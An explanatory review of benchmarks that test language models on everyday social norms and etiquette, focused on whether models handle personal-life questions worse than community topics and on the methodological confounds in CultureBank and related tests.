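# Language models and everyday social norms: etiquette and personal-life questions compared with community topics

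## What is a social norm, and how is a language model tested on one?

A social norm is a shared, mostly unwritten expectation about how people in a group should behave in a given situation. No law settles how close to stand to a stranger in a lift or whether to bring something to a colleague's dinner, but most adults know roughly what the people around them expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares norms to a grammar because they fix what a group accepts and nobody designed them. Norms also differ in strength. According to the encyclopedia's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, a norm can mark conduct as appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. For example, tipping after a restaurant meal is close to required in the United States but closer to a mistake in Japan.

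A language model is a program that has learned to write text by training on a very large body of it, and companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT on these models. Many of the questions people ask these assistants involve norms. Some concern etiquette, the social norms of polite conduct, such as greeting, visiting, gift-giving and table manners. Others require only social commonsense, which is everyday knowledge of how people act, feel and react to one another. For example, someone who drops dinner on the floor will probably want to mop it up.

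Questions also differ in whom they are about. A personal-life question asks what a particular person should do in a relationship or situation, such as "My Japanese in-laws have invited me for New Year, so what do I bring?" A community topic is a question about a group as a whole, such as its identity, its traditions or its contact with other cultures. One example is "How do Japanese families celebrate New Year?" Good answers to both kinds of question draw on mostly the same facts, so it would be a little surprising if models handled one kind much better than the other. Whether they appear to do so depends a good deal on the testing method.

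### What people do and what they approve of

In ordinary speech, "the norm" can mean what most people do or what most people think is right. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called the first a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm, and showed in a hospital car park that the two can differ. They put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. When the floor was already covered in rubbish, 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when an accomplice first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill there. The state of the floor changed the evidence of what other people had done, but presumably not the general disapproval of littering.

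On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think one ought to. Neither belief makes a social norm by itself. People brush their teeth without caring whether anyone else does, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats tooth-brushing as only a shared habit. A norm can also persist when few people visibly follow it. The same entry cites a report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. The sharing rule was still strong enough that they avoided situations where it would apply.

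This matters for anyone writing a test, because "Do people tip in Japan?" and "Is it rude to tip in Japan?" are different questions and might well have different answers in a district full of foreign tourists.

### From American crowdworkers to many cultures

Large tests of this kind of knowledge date from about 2019. The models that struggled with the early tests are long out of use, but later work still borrows the tests' designs. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) collected about 38,000 multiple-choice questions on social commonsense. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote short scenes and asked why a character acted as they did, how someone would feel afterwards, or what a character would do next. BERT-large, the best model tested, answered 64.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for people.

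For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) took 104,000 situations from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a corpus of short stories, and asked crowdworkers to write down the rules of thumb behind each one, as if explaining them to a five-year-old. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, including that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Their instructions included the example of a customer who had not tipped a cashier, for which a good rule was that not tipping cashiers in shops is usually OK.

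A rule like that leaves out most of the circumstances. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes them. Its annotators were given a behaviour and a setting and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a café is appropriate for a customer but not for a barista on shift. The collection has 155,000 such norms. Its "expected" label covers both what duty requires and what is merely very likely, so it combines injunctive and descriptive norms.

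The makers of both rule collections said whose norms they had recorded. Forbes and colleagues limited theirs to English-speaking cultures in North America. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) adds that all the annotators for that collection lived in the United States and that most rules were labelled by only one of them. In 2022, Ziems and colleagues also recruited only English speakers living in the United States. They describe an annotator, apparently familiar with Cambodian New Year, who marked honouring one's ancestors on that day as normal, while another who did not know the custom marked it as unexpected. A test that relied on annotators like the second would penalise a model for correctly judging the custom normal.

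By then people all over the world were using language models, and researchers began to look for norms outside the United States. For *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) used the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on community interviews. They had GPT-4 Turbo turn its etiquette entries for 75 countries into about 2,600 short situations about basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gift-giving. The norms no longer came only from American sources, but this approach had other problems. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks (standard test sets) on culture and objected, among other things, that test-makers often treat a country as a culture and assume consensus where its people disagree.

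### One norm, four tests

Restaurant staff in Japan do not expect a tip and may hand one back. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a language model answers questions about this norm correctly.

The simplest way to test a language model on a social norm is to describe an act and ask whether it is acceptable. For example, Anna finishes her dinner in Kyoto and leaves 1,000 yen on the table for the waiter. Rao and colleagues use this format, with "neutral" as a third answer for situations that no relevant norm covers. They keep place names out of the story and supply the context separately. In one version the model gets the rule itself (here, "avoid leaving a tip"), in another only the country, and in a third the country plus an abstract value such as respect for staff. A model that answers wrongly when given the rule has some problem other than not knowing it. In 2024, the best models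 scored below 82% with the rule supplied, while two graduate students reached 95.6%.

Verdicts are easy to score, but they are a coarse measure. A model that tends to answer "yes" will do well on acceptable acts and badly on the rest, and Rao and colleagues saw signs of this tendency. Researchers also have to decide where "acceptable" begins. For *CultureBank*, a collection of cultural practices drawn from TikTok and Reddit comments, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a yes/no test in which the right answer was "yes" if more than half of the relevant comments agreed with the practice. GPT-3.5 scored 65.4 out of 100 and the generally stronger GPT-4 only 58.9, with the "yes" and "no" cases weighted equally. The researchers found that this was partly because many customs have no clear threshold and GPT-4 answered the borderline ones more cautiously. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-3.5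 knows more about culture.

Multiple choice avoids the threshold. Anna has finished her meal in Kyoto and wants to show her appreciation. Should she (a) leave 15% on the table, (b) thank the staff and leave no money, or (c) press a note into the waiter's hand? The model only has to pick the best of three, and guessing scores 33.3% on average. But the wording of the options can give away the answer. When Sap and colleagues showed BERT-large only the answers, without the scene or the question, it still scored 45.5%, against 66.0% on the same set with everything visible. The answers alone therefore accounted for more than a third of its improvement over guessing. The researchers had tried to prevent this by using wrong answers that other workers had written as right answers to a different question about the same scene. In the tipping item, a model could pick (b) merely because it is the only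 option in which Anna gives no money. Even without such leaks, a high score shows that a model can recognise the right conduct among the options, but not that it would suggest it unprompted.

A third method is to have the model predict survey results. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), the researchers told four models to imagine people from a named society rating how appropriate a behaviour is, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5, and to estimate the average rating. For example, if a model estimated −1.5 for tipping in Japan, it would be close if the real average were −1.0 and far off if it were +1.0, and the score can reflect that difference. The researchers also had the models estimate the ratings from twenty years earlier.

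The quality of the survey limits what such a test can show. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans, who scored 37 behaviours in 15 situations on a scale from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each combination. The typical average had a standard error of 0.32, so a difference of 0.3 between a model's prediction and the average may be due to sampling error. An average near the midpoint can also mean either that respondents were indifferent or that half strongly disapproved and half strongly approved. Finally, predicting other people's approval is a different task from advising someone.

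Asking a model for open-ended advice is the test closest to ordinary use. Shi and colleagues use tipping as an example. They start with a cultural descriptor, a structured record of one practice of one cultural group, and have a model invent a person who might encounter that practice. In this example, the person is a generous American planning a first trip to Japan who wants to know how to show gratitude without offending anyone. The model under test writes open-ended advice for this person. A second model, in this case GPT-4, then judges whether the advice entails the reference norm, which is the statement of the norm that the answer should contain. The probability the judge gives to "yes" is the entailment score.

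Unlike the other formats, this one shows what a model brings up on its own. But the score is only as good as the reference norm, and the one for tipping is confused. It states that in Japan "it is customary for customers to attempt to tip service staff", then that the culture regards this as rude or unnecessary, and then that many people find the practice unusual. One likely cause is a processing step in which the researchers could rewrite negative statements as positive ones and record disagreement separately, so that "Japanese people do not tip" became "Japanese people tip", with an agreement of zero. A model that tells the traveller not to tip has given good advice but could still lose marks for leaving out the custom of trying to tip. As a partial check, two annotators compared pairs of answers and broadly agreed with the automatic ranking, though they found it hard to say which answer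 was more culturally aware, partly because they did not belong to the cultures in question.

### Direct and embedded questions

A direct question names the norm or asks about it, as in Rao and colleagues' example, "Is it okay to eat with your left hand in India?" An embedded question is a request for help in which a norm matters but isn't mentioned, so the model has to notice it. An example is "I'm taking six colleagues to dinner in Osaka and the bill will be about 40,000 yen. How much cash should I bring so that the staff are happy?" A model can add 20% and give a confident wrong answer without considering whether people tip in Japan.

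Whether a question is direct or embedded does not depend on which of the four formats it uses. The Osaka dinner could be a multiple-choice item, and many open-ended questions are direct. Rao and colleagues' situations fall in between, because the story does not name the norm but the closing question about acceptability signals that there is one. Truly embedded questions are hard to write. Shi and colleagues instructed their question-writing model never to mention the descriptor's behaviour in the question, but the American traveller still asks, "How do I navigate tipping in Japan without causing any misunderstandings?"

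A model that gets the direct question wrong probably lacks the norm. If it answers correctly but then tells the host in Osaka to bring an extra 8,000 yen, it has the norm but did not apply it. Shi and colleagues found this second kind of failure in GPT-4, which gave a good deal of accurate information about many cultures when asked directly but sometimes gave the same generic advice to people in quite different cultural settings.

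The form of a question also complicates comparisons between subjects. People asking about communities tend to ask directly because they already know that a custom is the issue, while the norm is often embedded in personal-life questions because the person asking does not know it is the issue. If a model scores lower on personal-life questions, the subject may be harder for it, or the norm may have been harder to spot. A test cannot distinguish these explanations if topic and question form vary together.

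## Do models do worse on etiquette and personal life than on community topics?

A search found no study that compares how well language models answer questions about etiquette and personal life with how well they answer questions about community topics, such as a group's identity or its exchanges with other cultures. The claim that they do worse on etiquette and personal life is therefore a hypothesis for now. The claim probably comes from CultureBank, because it uses almost the same words as some of CultureBank's topics. Shi and colleagues sorted its cultural descriptors into 36 topics, including "Social Norms and Etiquette", "Community and Identity" and "Cultural Exchange".

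CultureBank has two halves, one from TikTok and one from Reddit. Shi and colleagues remark that the Reddit half has more about community and identity, while the TikTok half has more about daily life, including etiquette. This remark describes what people discuss on the two sites, though it could be misread as a finding about how well models perform. The researchers tested models only on the TikTok half and didn't break the scores down by topic.

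Later studies using CultureBank don't compare these topics either. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,051 questions from the TikTok half and 834 from the Reddit half but pooled the results. *CAReDiO* (2025) treats CultureBank as one of six cultural training sets, and *CulturePark* (2024) uses it to train models for Arabic and Korean culture and reports the results by culture. Benchmarks with other categories don't clearly support the claim that models do worse on etiquette and personal life. In *CARE* (2025), two models scored at least as well on Chinese social norms as on Chinese cultural entities, and in *MindVote* (2025), models did better on lifestyle and social issues than on technology and entertainment.

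### From comments to cultural descriptors

Each step in building CultureBank affected which norms ended up in the test and how they were worded. Shi and colleagues began with 34,000 TikTok posts tagged #culturaldifference or #cultureshock and collected 720,000 English comments, dating from May 2019 to August 2023. Three student researchers labelled 280 examples as culturally relevant or not. They were told to be open-minded, so they rejected "cool post" but kept "we also do the same". A small classifier trained on these labels, which was right about 79% of the time, then cut the comments to 400,000.

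Next, a language model (Llama-2-70B) filled in a form for each comment, with fields for the cultural group, the setting, who does what to whom, and why. If a commenter wrote that children in Norway get sweets only on Saturdays, the model would enter "Norwegian" as the group, "children" as the actor and "eat sweets only on Saturdays" as the behaviour. It would also record a 1 if the commenter treated the behaviour as normal, or a 0 if not. Human checkers found 82% of the extracted fields correct.

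Under the instructions for this step, the model had to skip any behaviour common to many cultures and return nothing if the comment did not identify a group. CultureBank would therefore not include "Knock before you enter someone's bedroom" unless a commenter presented it as specific to some group.

People describe the same custom in different ways, so the researchers used software to group records with similar meanings. They dropped clusters of fewer than five comments because they thought a practice mentioned once or twice might only be one person's experience. A second model, Mixtral-8x7B, condensed each remaining cluster into one descriptor and kept only the dominant opinion where comments conflicted. The agreement level is the average of the 1s and 0s. If four commenters confirm the Saturday rule and a fifth says her family ignores it, the level is 0.8. CultureBank's actual descriptor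 of this Norwegian custom has an agreement level of 0.8 and adds that Norwegians avoid unwrapped sweets.

The topic labels came from a looser process. A language model found 100 recurring themes, the researchers merged these by hand into 36 topics, and a model then assigned each descriptor to exactly one topic. Many descriptors could fit several topics. One about Saturday sweets, for example, could go under "Food and Dining", "Family Traditions and Heritage" or "Social Norms and Etiquette". The researchers report accuracy checks for most steps but not for topic labelling, which weakens any claim about topics.

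Finally, they removed offensive and controversial material. Automatic filters and a list of keywords, including "alcohol", "sex" and "shame", flagged descriptors for human review. Reviewers removed, among other things, "very personal experience", such as toxic behaviour within a family. This rule is sensible for a public dataset, but together with the five-comment minimum and the focus on distinctive customs, it excludes much of what people ask about in private life. CultureBank has no "personal life" topic. The closest are "Family Dynamics", "Relationships and Marriage", "Social Interactions" and "Household and Daily Life", which together make up 7.8% of the TikTok half and 5.8% of the Reddit half.

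### Every test question is a personal one

In the advice test described earlier, Shi and colleagues had the question-writing model give every invented person a personal experience or everyday problem to ask about, such as a trip or a difficulty in a relationship. For a descriptor about Icelandic parents letting their babies nap outdoors in the cold, the model wrote a question from a newcomer to Reykjavik whose colleagues plan to bring small children to an outdoor team event. The newcomer is worried about the cold, doesn't want to offend anyone and asks what to do.

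Descriptors about communities went through the same process, so all of the CultureBank questions are personal, and only the subject of the reference norm changes. Breaking the scores down by topic would therefore not compare personal-life questions with community questions, and half of the claim can't be tested on CultureBank as it stands.

The questions also vary in quality. A second model checked that each question was relevant to its descriptor without revealing it, and human annotators then judged 43 of 50 sampled questions to be grounded in the descriptor. Even an excellent answer to the other seven might not mention the reference norm. If such questions are more common for some topics than others, scores would differ between topics even if the models handled them equally well.

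### Why the two halves differ

Reddit users seldom use hashtags, so for the second half Shi and colleagues searched posts and comments for cultural keywords. This gave 7 million comments, which a new classifier cut to 2.6 million, and the researchers processed a random 528,000 of them. They also used a different model to extract the descriptors. The result was 11,236 descriptors of 1,850 cultural groups, compared with 11,754 descriptors of 730 groups from TikTok. The topics differ considerably:

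| Topic | TikTok | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Social Norms and Etiquette | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Cultural Exchange | 6.6% | 19.8% |
| Community and Identity | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| The other 33 topics | 75.6% | 54.8% |

Some of this probably comes from how the researchers searched. For Reddit, they used the tags "#culturalexchange" and the very broad "#culture", which they didn't use for TikTok. The forums that supplied the most relevant Reddit comments included AskAnAmerican, AskEurope, france and thenetherlands, where national identity is an obvious subject. On TikTok, they searched for culture shock, and people are often shocked by how others eat or greet each other. The researchers warn that these tags favour surprising customs and leave out more mundane ones. The table therefore can't show how often people on either site discuss etiquette in general.

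### How the models scored

The test used 1,169 descriptors from the TikTok half. Average entailment scores, out of 100, were 66.9 for Mixtral-8x7B, 66.1 for GPT-4, and 62.5 for Llama-2-7B, the weakest of the six standard models. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Scores varied more with the number of comments behind a descriptor. GPT-4 scored 75.8 on descriptors with more than 50 comments, 67.9 on those with 20 to 50, and 65.0 on the rest. The other five models also did best on the most discussed customs. This may be because models have read more about these customs. However, only 70 descriptors had more than 50 comments, so the standard error of GPT-4's 75.8 could be as high as five points.

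The direct test doesn't fit that explanation very well. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether most people in a group would agree with a practice, it scored 56.7 on the most discussed customs and 58.9 on the least discussed. If it knew the popular customs better, we would expect it to score higher on them here too. This is weak evidence, since the direct test had the threshold problem described earlier. Another possible explanation is that a summary of 80 comments tends to be broader than a summary of six, and a broad statement is easier for an answer to cover.

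The two tests also ranked the models differently. Mixtral-8x7B gave the best advice by entailment score but scored only 41.5 on the direct test, while GPT-3.5 led the direct test with 65.4 and came second to last on advice. The choice of test could also change which topics look hard.

When Shi and colleagues read some of the answers, they found that GPT-4 sometimes gave generic advice instead of using norms it had learned. In one example, a health-conscious backpacker asks how to enjoy European dairy products safely, without waste and with respect for local culture. GPT-4 gave ten tips, such as eating smaller portions, drinking plenty of water and researching local specialities, but it named no specialities and no country's customs.

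The researchers tried to fix this by training the models further, first on 9,402 descriptors and then on 2,000 questions the models had answered poorly, paired with answers written using the reference norm. Entailment scores rose slightly, from 66.9 to 68.7 for the better of two versions of Mixtral-8x7B and from 62.5 to 64.7 for Llama-2-7B. Two human judges saw a larger difference. In 50 comparisons, they preferred the other version of the trained Mixtral to GPT-4 46% of the time and GPT-4 16% of the time, with the rest tied.

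The judges rated answers on cultural awareness, readability and relevance, but not accuracy, so an answer could sound more culturally aware and still be worse advice. In the backpacker example, the trained model's answer was much more specific, recommending artisanal cheese shops in France and Parmigiano Reggiano in Italy. But it also recommended Prosciutto di Parma, which is a ham, and included the false claim that ageing raw-milk cheese eliminates any harmful bacteria, when it only reduces the risk.

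Results on other cultural tests were mixed. The trained Mixtral models came slightly closer to the answers people in different countries gave in opinion surveys. On a test of inferences about American and Indian customs, one version gained about a point and the other lost between three and six. The researchers didn't report these results by topic either, so it is unclear whether the training helped more with etiquette than with community topics.

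### How much could the mix of topics explain?

If a model did worse on the TikTok half of CultureBank than on the other half, that alone would not show that etiquette is harder than community topics, even though the TikTok half has more etiquette and less about communities. A made-up example shows how much of such a gap the mix of topics could explain.

Let the model score 75 on the two community topics ("Cultural Exchange" and "Community and Identity") and 60 on everything else, whichever site the descriptor comes from. The community topics make up 11.55% of the TikTok half and 38.79% of the Reddit half, so the averages would be:

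- TikTok: 0.1155 × 75 + 0.8845 × 60 ≈ 61.7
- Reddit: 0.3879 × 75 + 0.6121 × 60 ≈ 65.8

A 15-point difference between topics thus becomes a difference of only about four points between the sites. Even if etiquette were especially hard, with the model scoring 50 on it and 60 on the remaining topics, the gap between the sites would grow only from 4.1 to 4.7 points.

In the simple version of the example, the gap between the sites is always about 27% of the gap between the topics. A ten-point gap between TikTok and Reddit would therefore require a gap of about 37 points between community topics and everything else. That seems implausibly large, so most of the gap between the sites would need another cause. One possible cause is that Reddit comments are much longer, so the descriptors made from them may have more detail or a different style. The switch to another extraction model and vague reference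 norms could also contribute.

The error can also run the other way. Suppose topic makes no difference, but the model scores 60 on every TikTok descriptor and 66 on every Reddit one. Of the 2,305 etiquette descriptors, 68% come from TikTok, while 76% of the 5,795 community descriptors come from Reddit. Pooling the two halves and sorting the results by topic would give averages of 61.9 for etiquette and 64.5 for the community topics. The model would appear to be 2.6 points worse at etiquette only because of where the descriptors came from.

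Comparing topics within one site avoids both problems. Shi and colleagues released CultureBank with its topic labels, so anyone could do this. The original test set is rather small, though. If its mix of topics matches that of the whole TikTok half, it has about 150 etiquette descriptors and 135 community ones, and a gap of up to about 11 points could be chance. Models that have not trained on CultureBank could instead be tested on the whole TikTok half, which has 1,576 etiquette descriptors and 1,412 community ones. A four-point gap would then be fairly convincing evidence of a difference in scores, but not yet of a difference in ability.

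### Are broad community statements easier to score well on?

The entailment score depends on the reference norm as well as the answer. An answer entails a statement if anyone who accepts the answer must also accept the statement. Less specific statements are easier to entail. For example, an answer that tells visitors to bring flowers entails that they should bring a gift, but the reverse isn't true.

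Some of CultureBank's descriptors contain very little specific information. One at the start of Shi and colleagues' paper begins, "Globally, people express pride, celebrate, and respect cultural diversity". Nearly any polite answer about meeting people from another country would entail most of that. According to another, Italian Americans identify as Italian American, with varying levels of connection to Italian heritage. If someone asks how to talk to an Italian American grandfather about the family's past, a model can cover most of this descriptor just by remarking that people feel differently about their heritage.

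The Norwegian custom is much harder to match. A mother who has just moved to Tromsø might ask what to put out for her son's classmates on a Wednesday afternoon. To match the reference norm, the answer has to mention that sweets are for Saturdays, and a strict judge might also require the point about unwrapped sweets. General advice to ask the other parents what they prefer would be sensible but score close to zero.

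If community descriptors tend to be generic statements and etiquette descriptors tend to describe specific customs, models would score higher on communities even if they knew both subjects equally well. GPT-4 sometimes gave generic advice, which would widen the gap because such advice can match a generic statement but not a specific custom.

The rewriting of negative rules, which probably garbled the Japanese tipping norm, is another likely source of trouble for etiquette, because many etiquette rules forbid something. It probably garbled fewer statements about identity, which are seldom prohibitions. The rewriting was also inconsistent, since the descriptor for Australia is still negative ("tipping is not common"). Its agreement level is 0.5, and it is unclear what half of the commenters disagreed with.

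Some evidence suggests that community statements are not vaguer. When annotators checked samples for descriptors too generic to be meaningful, 84.5% of the TikTok sample and 85.0% of the Reddit sample passed. The share of community descriptors is more than three times as high in the Reddit half as in the TikTok half, so if these descriptors were much vaguer, we would expect the Reddit sample to do worse. But the check was yes or no, and "US people notice a difference in measurement units when travelling" passed, so a descriptor could pass and still be very easy to entail.

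Broad statements can also be hard to match. One descriptor states that Americans in France experience culture shock and express surprise at differences in lifestyle, food and social norms. If an American asks how to keep her electricity bill down in Lyon, the answer will probably be about electricity, and it could be excellent without mentioning culture shock.

Researchers could help settle the matter with a simple control: scoring answers to unrelated questions against the same reference norms, much as Sap and colleagues measured how well a model did without seeing the question. Suppose unrelated answers averaged 40 on community descriptors and 15 on etiquette descriptors. A model whose answers to the actual questions scored 75 and 60 would then be 35 points above the baseline on communities and 45 points above it on etiquette, so by that measure it would be doing better on etiquette.

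## Do other benchmarks rank the topics the same way?

Several other benchmarks sort their questions into categories, but these don't match CultureBank's. None has a close equivalent of "Community and Identity". The nearest comparisons, each from a different kind of test, are etiquette with law, family life with politics, and lifestyle with the interests of online communities.

### Etiquette and law

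In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues tested ten large models on embedded questions about customs and laws in ten countries. For each country, a model with web search proposed mistakes people might make, and two native speakers' rankings determined which 20 to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 then hid each mistake in longer requests, and five requests per mistake went into the test. For example, someone in Ankara might ask for a timetable and shopping list for an office breakfast and mention that the leftover bread will go in the bin, which is considered disrespectful in Türkiye. The model passes if its answer recognises the problem. GPT-5.2 marked the answers and agreed with native speakers on 87.6% of a sample of 350.

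On average, the models noticed 49.9% of the problems. The scores by category, in percent, were:

| Category | All ten models | Seven strongest | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 56.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Hierarchy and address | 53.8 | 65.6 | 74.0 |
| Death and mourning | 53.6 | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| Daily life and public conduct | 50.8 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| Food and hospitality | 50.6 | 67.2 | 80.7 |
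| Symbolic taboos and gifts | 31.5 | 41.2 | 54.7 |

The middle column leaves out Grok 4.20, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which each noticed at most about a quarter of the problems. Symbolic taboos and gifts came last for all ten models. This category covers unlucky numbers, colours with bad associations and offensive gifts, such as chrysanthemums in France, where they symbolise death.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the order depends on which norms people write down. Laws and rules of formal address appear in official documents and etiquette guides, while symbolic taboos tend to stay implicit. The bottom of the table fits this explanation better than the top. Hierarchy and address comes second overall only because the three weakest models did relatively well on it, noticing 26% of those problems compared with 17% of all problems. It comes fourth among the seven strongest models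 and fifth for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Laws may come first for another reason. Companies train assistants to be careful about anything illegal, so a model might warn about a law more readily than about a superstition it knows equally well. Some mistakes are also easier to hide in a request. Chrysanthemums can be one word in a shopping list, while a plan to photograph an army base would usually stand out. The score is the same whether a model doesn't know a taboo, overlooks it, or treats it as too minor to mention.

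A second experiment comes closer to separating them. The researchers gave the same models 200 short requests, one for each custom or law, without a larger task around them. Recognition rose to 83.2%. Choi and colleagues call these requests direct, but they differ from the direct questions discussed so far because the person still plans the mistake without realising it. For example, someone might ask, "How do I get rid of a bag of stale bread?" The models evidently knew many customs that they failed to mention during a longer task, although the researchers note that the two sets of requests also differ in framing and length. Every model did worse on the long requests, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 87.9% to 72.7%, and Grok 4.20 from 83.9% to 25.4%.

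The researchers don't break down the scores for short requests by category. The scores for gift taboos would help show whether models don't know these taboos or just fail to notice them.

We can't learn much about community topics from this. The test mainly compares kinds of etiquette, since five of its six categories are broadly etiquette and the sixth is law. Models scored eight points higher on law than on the five etiquette categories taken together. The difference would be only four points without symbolic taboos and gifts.

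### Polls and surveys

Two other tests have models predict opinions, and in both of them some personal subjects look relatively easy.

*MindVote* contains 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo, each in the original language and in translation. In one poll, people rated how threatened they felt by AI replacing their job, with four answers from "not at all" to "very". A model estimates what share of voters chose each answer, using the question and notes on the platform, the topic and recent events. Its score, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, depends on how much of the vote would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the estimate into the real result.

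Fifteen models averaged 0.863 on social issues, 0.857 on lifestyle, 0.844 on careers, 0.838 on entertainment and 0.830 on technology. These differences are small: the gap between the highest and lowest topics is about an eighth of the gap between 0.701, the overall score for giving every answer an equal share, and about 0.972, the most that sampling error allows even an excellent estimate to score. The order also varies between models. Social issues came first for 11 of the 15, but DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on technology (0.889) than on lifestyle (0.887).

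The MindVote researchers think technology and entertainment are harder because online communities have their own jargon and norms, which change quickly. If so, the result goes against the idea that models are better at communities, although people who follow the same games or gadgets are not the kind of community that CultureBank describes. The researchers also removed polls with high toxicity scores, partly to exclude very controversial subjects, which probably made social issues easier. They give the equal-shares score only for all topics together. If votes on social issues tend to be more even, a cautious guess would score higher there without any knowledge of the subject.

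*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models can estimate how attitudes have changed. The researchers used two international surveys that together cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, and paired answers to the same question in the same country from an earlier and a later year. Each model estimated how answers were distributed in both years. The researchers counted a pair as correct if both estimates were within 0.10 of the survey results, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question with four ordered answers, an estimate that puts 30% of people one step too high is off by exactly 0.10.

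Where attitudes had changed a lot, the models did best on personal subjects. In the International Social Survey Programme, they got 40% of pairs right on family, compared with 22% on the role of government and 20% on social inequality. In the World Values Survey, they got 30% right on gender roles and family but only 17% on democracy and political engagement. Where attitudes had hardly changed, they got 71% right on democracy, the second-easiest topic in that survey. The order of topics from easiest to hardest was much the same for all six models where attitudes had changed a lot, but the easiest topics varied widely between models where attitudes were stable.

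The size of the changes doesn't explain the advantage for family, even though among the large changes in the International Social Survey Programme, those on family were the largest on average. One possible explanation is that opinion on family life moved in a similar direction in many countries, so a model could do well by assuming that people become more liberal over time. When the models changed their estimates, they moved them in the right direction for 94% of family pairs, but only about half the time on democracy, social inequality and work. The family questions cover opinions about family life, and Saha and colleagues note that their questions leave out everyday customs, so the results don't show whether a model knows, for example, how to behave at a family dinner.

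### What counts as personal?

The categories in *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) are closer to the split between etiquette and community topics. The researchers had GPT-4o sort 1,696 multiple-choice questions about 45 countries and regions into 17 topics in three groups: daily life, social etiquette and wider society. Social etiquette covers greetings, dining, gifts, and visiting and punctuality, while wider society includes celebrations, religion and politics. The researchers report accuracy by region and question type, not by topic, but they have released the questions, so someone could still compare the topics.

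But it would not answer the question for personal life. Family and dating both come under daily life, and the sample questions on them are about whole populations. One is about the age at which Germans commonly marry, and another about which of four gestures Moroccans don't commonly use to show respect to their grandparents. By the definitions used so far, these are closer to community topics than to personal-life questions.

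"Personal" can therefore refer to an attitude, a rule of conduct or one person's predicament. Questions about older relatives can be of any of these kinds. A survey of attitudes might measure what share of Spaniards think adult children have a duty to look after their parents. A question about conduct might be whether a guest in Morocco should greet the grandfather before the rest of the family. In a personal-life question, a woman whose father wants to move in with her might ask what to say to her brother, who has a spare room and hasn't offered it. Knowing the Spanish figure isn't necessary for advising her well, and a model could estimate it to within a percentage point and still give her poor advice.

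ChronoCulture and MindVote test how well models estimate opinion, and CulturalBench mostly tests knowledge of customs. XL-SafetyBench uses individual people's requests, but a model gets credit for noticing the custom, whether or not the rest of its advice is good. None of the four measures how well a model would help the woman with her brother.

Some classifications have no separate category for etiquette. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) derives its 12 main topics, including law, religion, medicine and education, from library catalogues. Etiquette presumably falls under social sciences, as it does in the Dewey Decimal system, so a score for that topic could combine questions about table manners with questions about economics.

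### Why category averages can mislead

The questions in one category may be harder than those in another for reasons unrelated to the topic, even if both categories are labelled correctly. CulturalBench has an easy version, where a model picks one of four options, and a hard version, where it judges each option true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the easy version, close to the human score of 92.4%, which left little room for scores to differ by topic. It scored 61.4% on the hard version.

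Chiu and colleagues also got 40.4% right on the easy version without using the questions, by always choosing the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name. Random guessing would get 25%. This method should work better for food or clothing, where the right answer may be a local word, than for punctuality. For example, the options in one question about Peru are different arrival times for a birthday party, and none of them seems closely associated with Peru.

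On the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer but only 20.9% on those with several, so topics can score differently just because they have different shares of each type. If 5% of the questions about gifts and 30% of the questions about food had several correct answers, and models knew both subjects equally well, they would average 48.2% on gifts and 41.0% on food.

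Filtering questions against an older model can distort the comparison further. CulturalBench's question writers tested their questions on a model and revised them to make them harder. The suggested revisions included adding a "not" and using wrong answers that would be right in the United States. In a pilot study, the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date. If it knew many customs about food but few about greetings, it might get a writer's first question about greetings wrong, while a question about food might need several rounds of revision. The finished questions about food would then be more obscure or more confusingly worded, and a newer model could score lower on food than on greetings even if it knew more about food.

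The pilot gives some reason to worry about this. After ten revisions, accuracy fell from 48.9% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 60.9% to 50.0% for the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so the added difficulty carried over to a model the writers had not been trying to beat.

Chiu and colleagues then kept only questions that had an answer chosen by at least four of five local annotators. This step cut the collection from over 3,000 questions to 1,696. It makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes questions about customs that people in the same country see differently. If people disagree more about etiquette than about public holidays, the remaining etiquette questions will be more clear-cut than etiquette usually is.

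The writers also chose their own subjects. Food accounted for 39% of the questions about Italy, and religion for 24% of those about Israel. On the hard version, models averaged 57.9% on North America and 37.8% on the Middle East, so a topic that Middle Eastern writers favoured could look difficult only because models score lower on questions about the region. XL-SafetyBench largely avoids this problem because every country has the same number of questions in each category.

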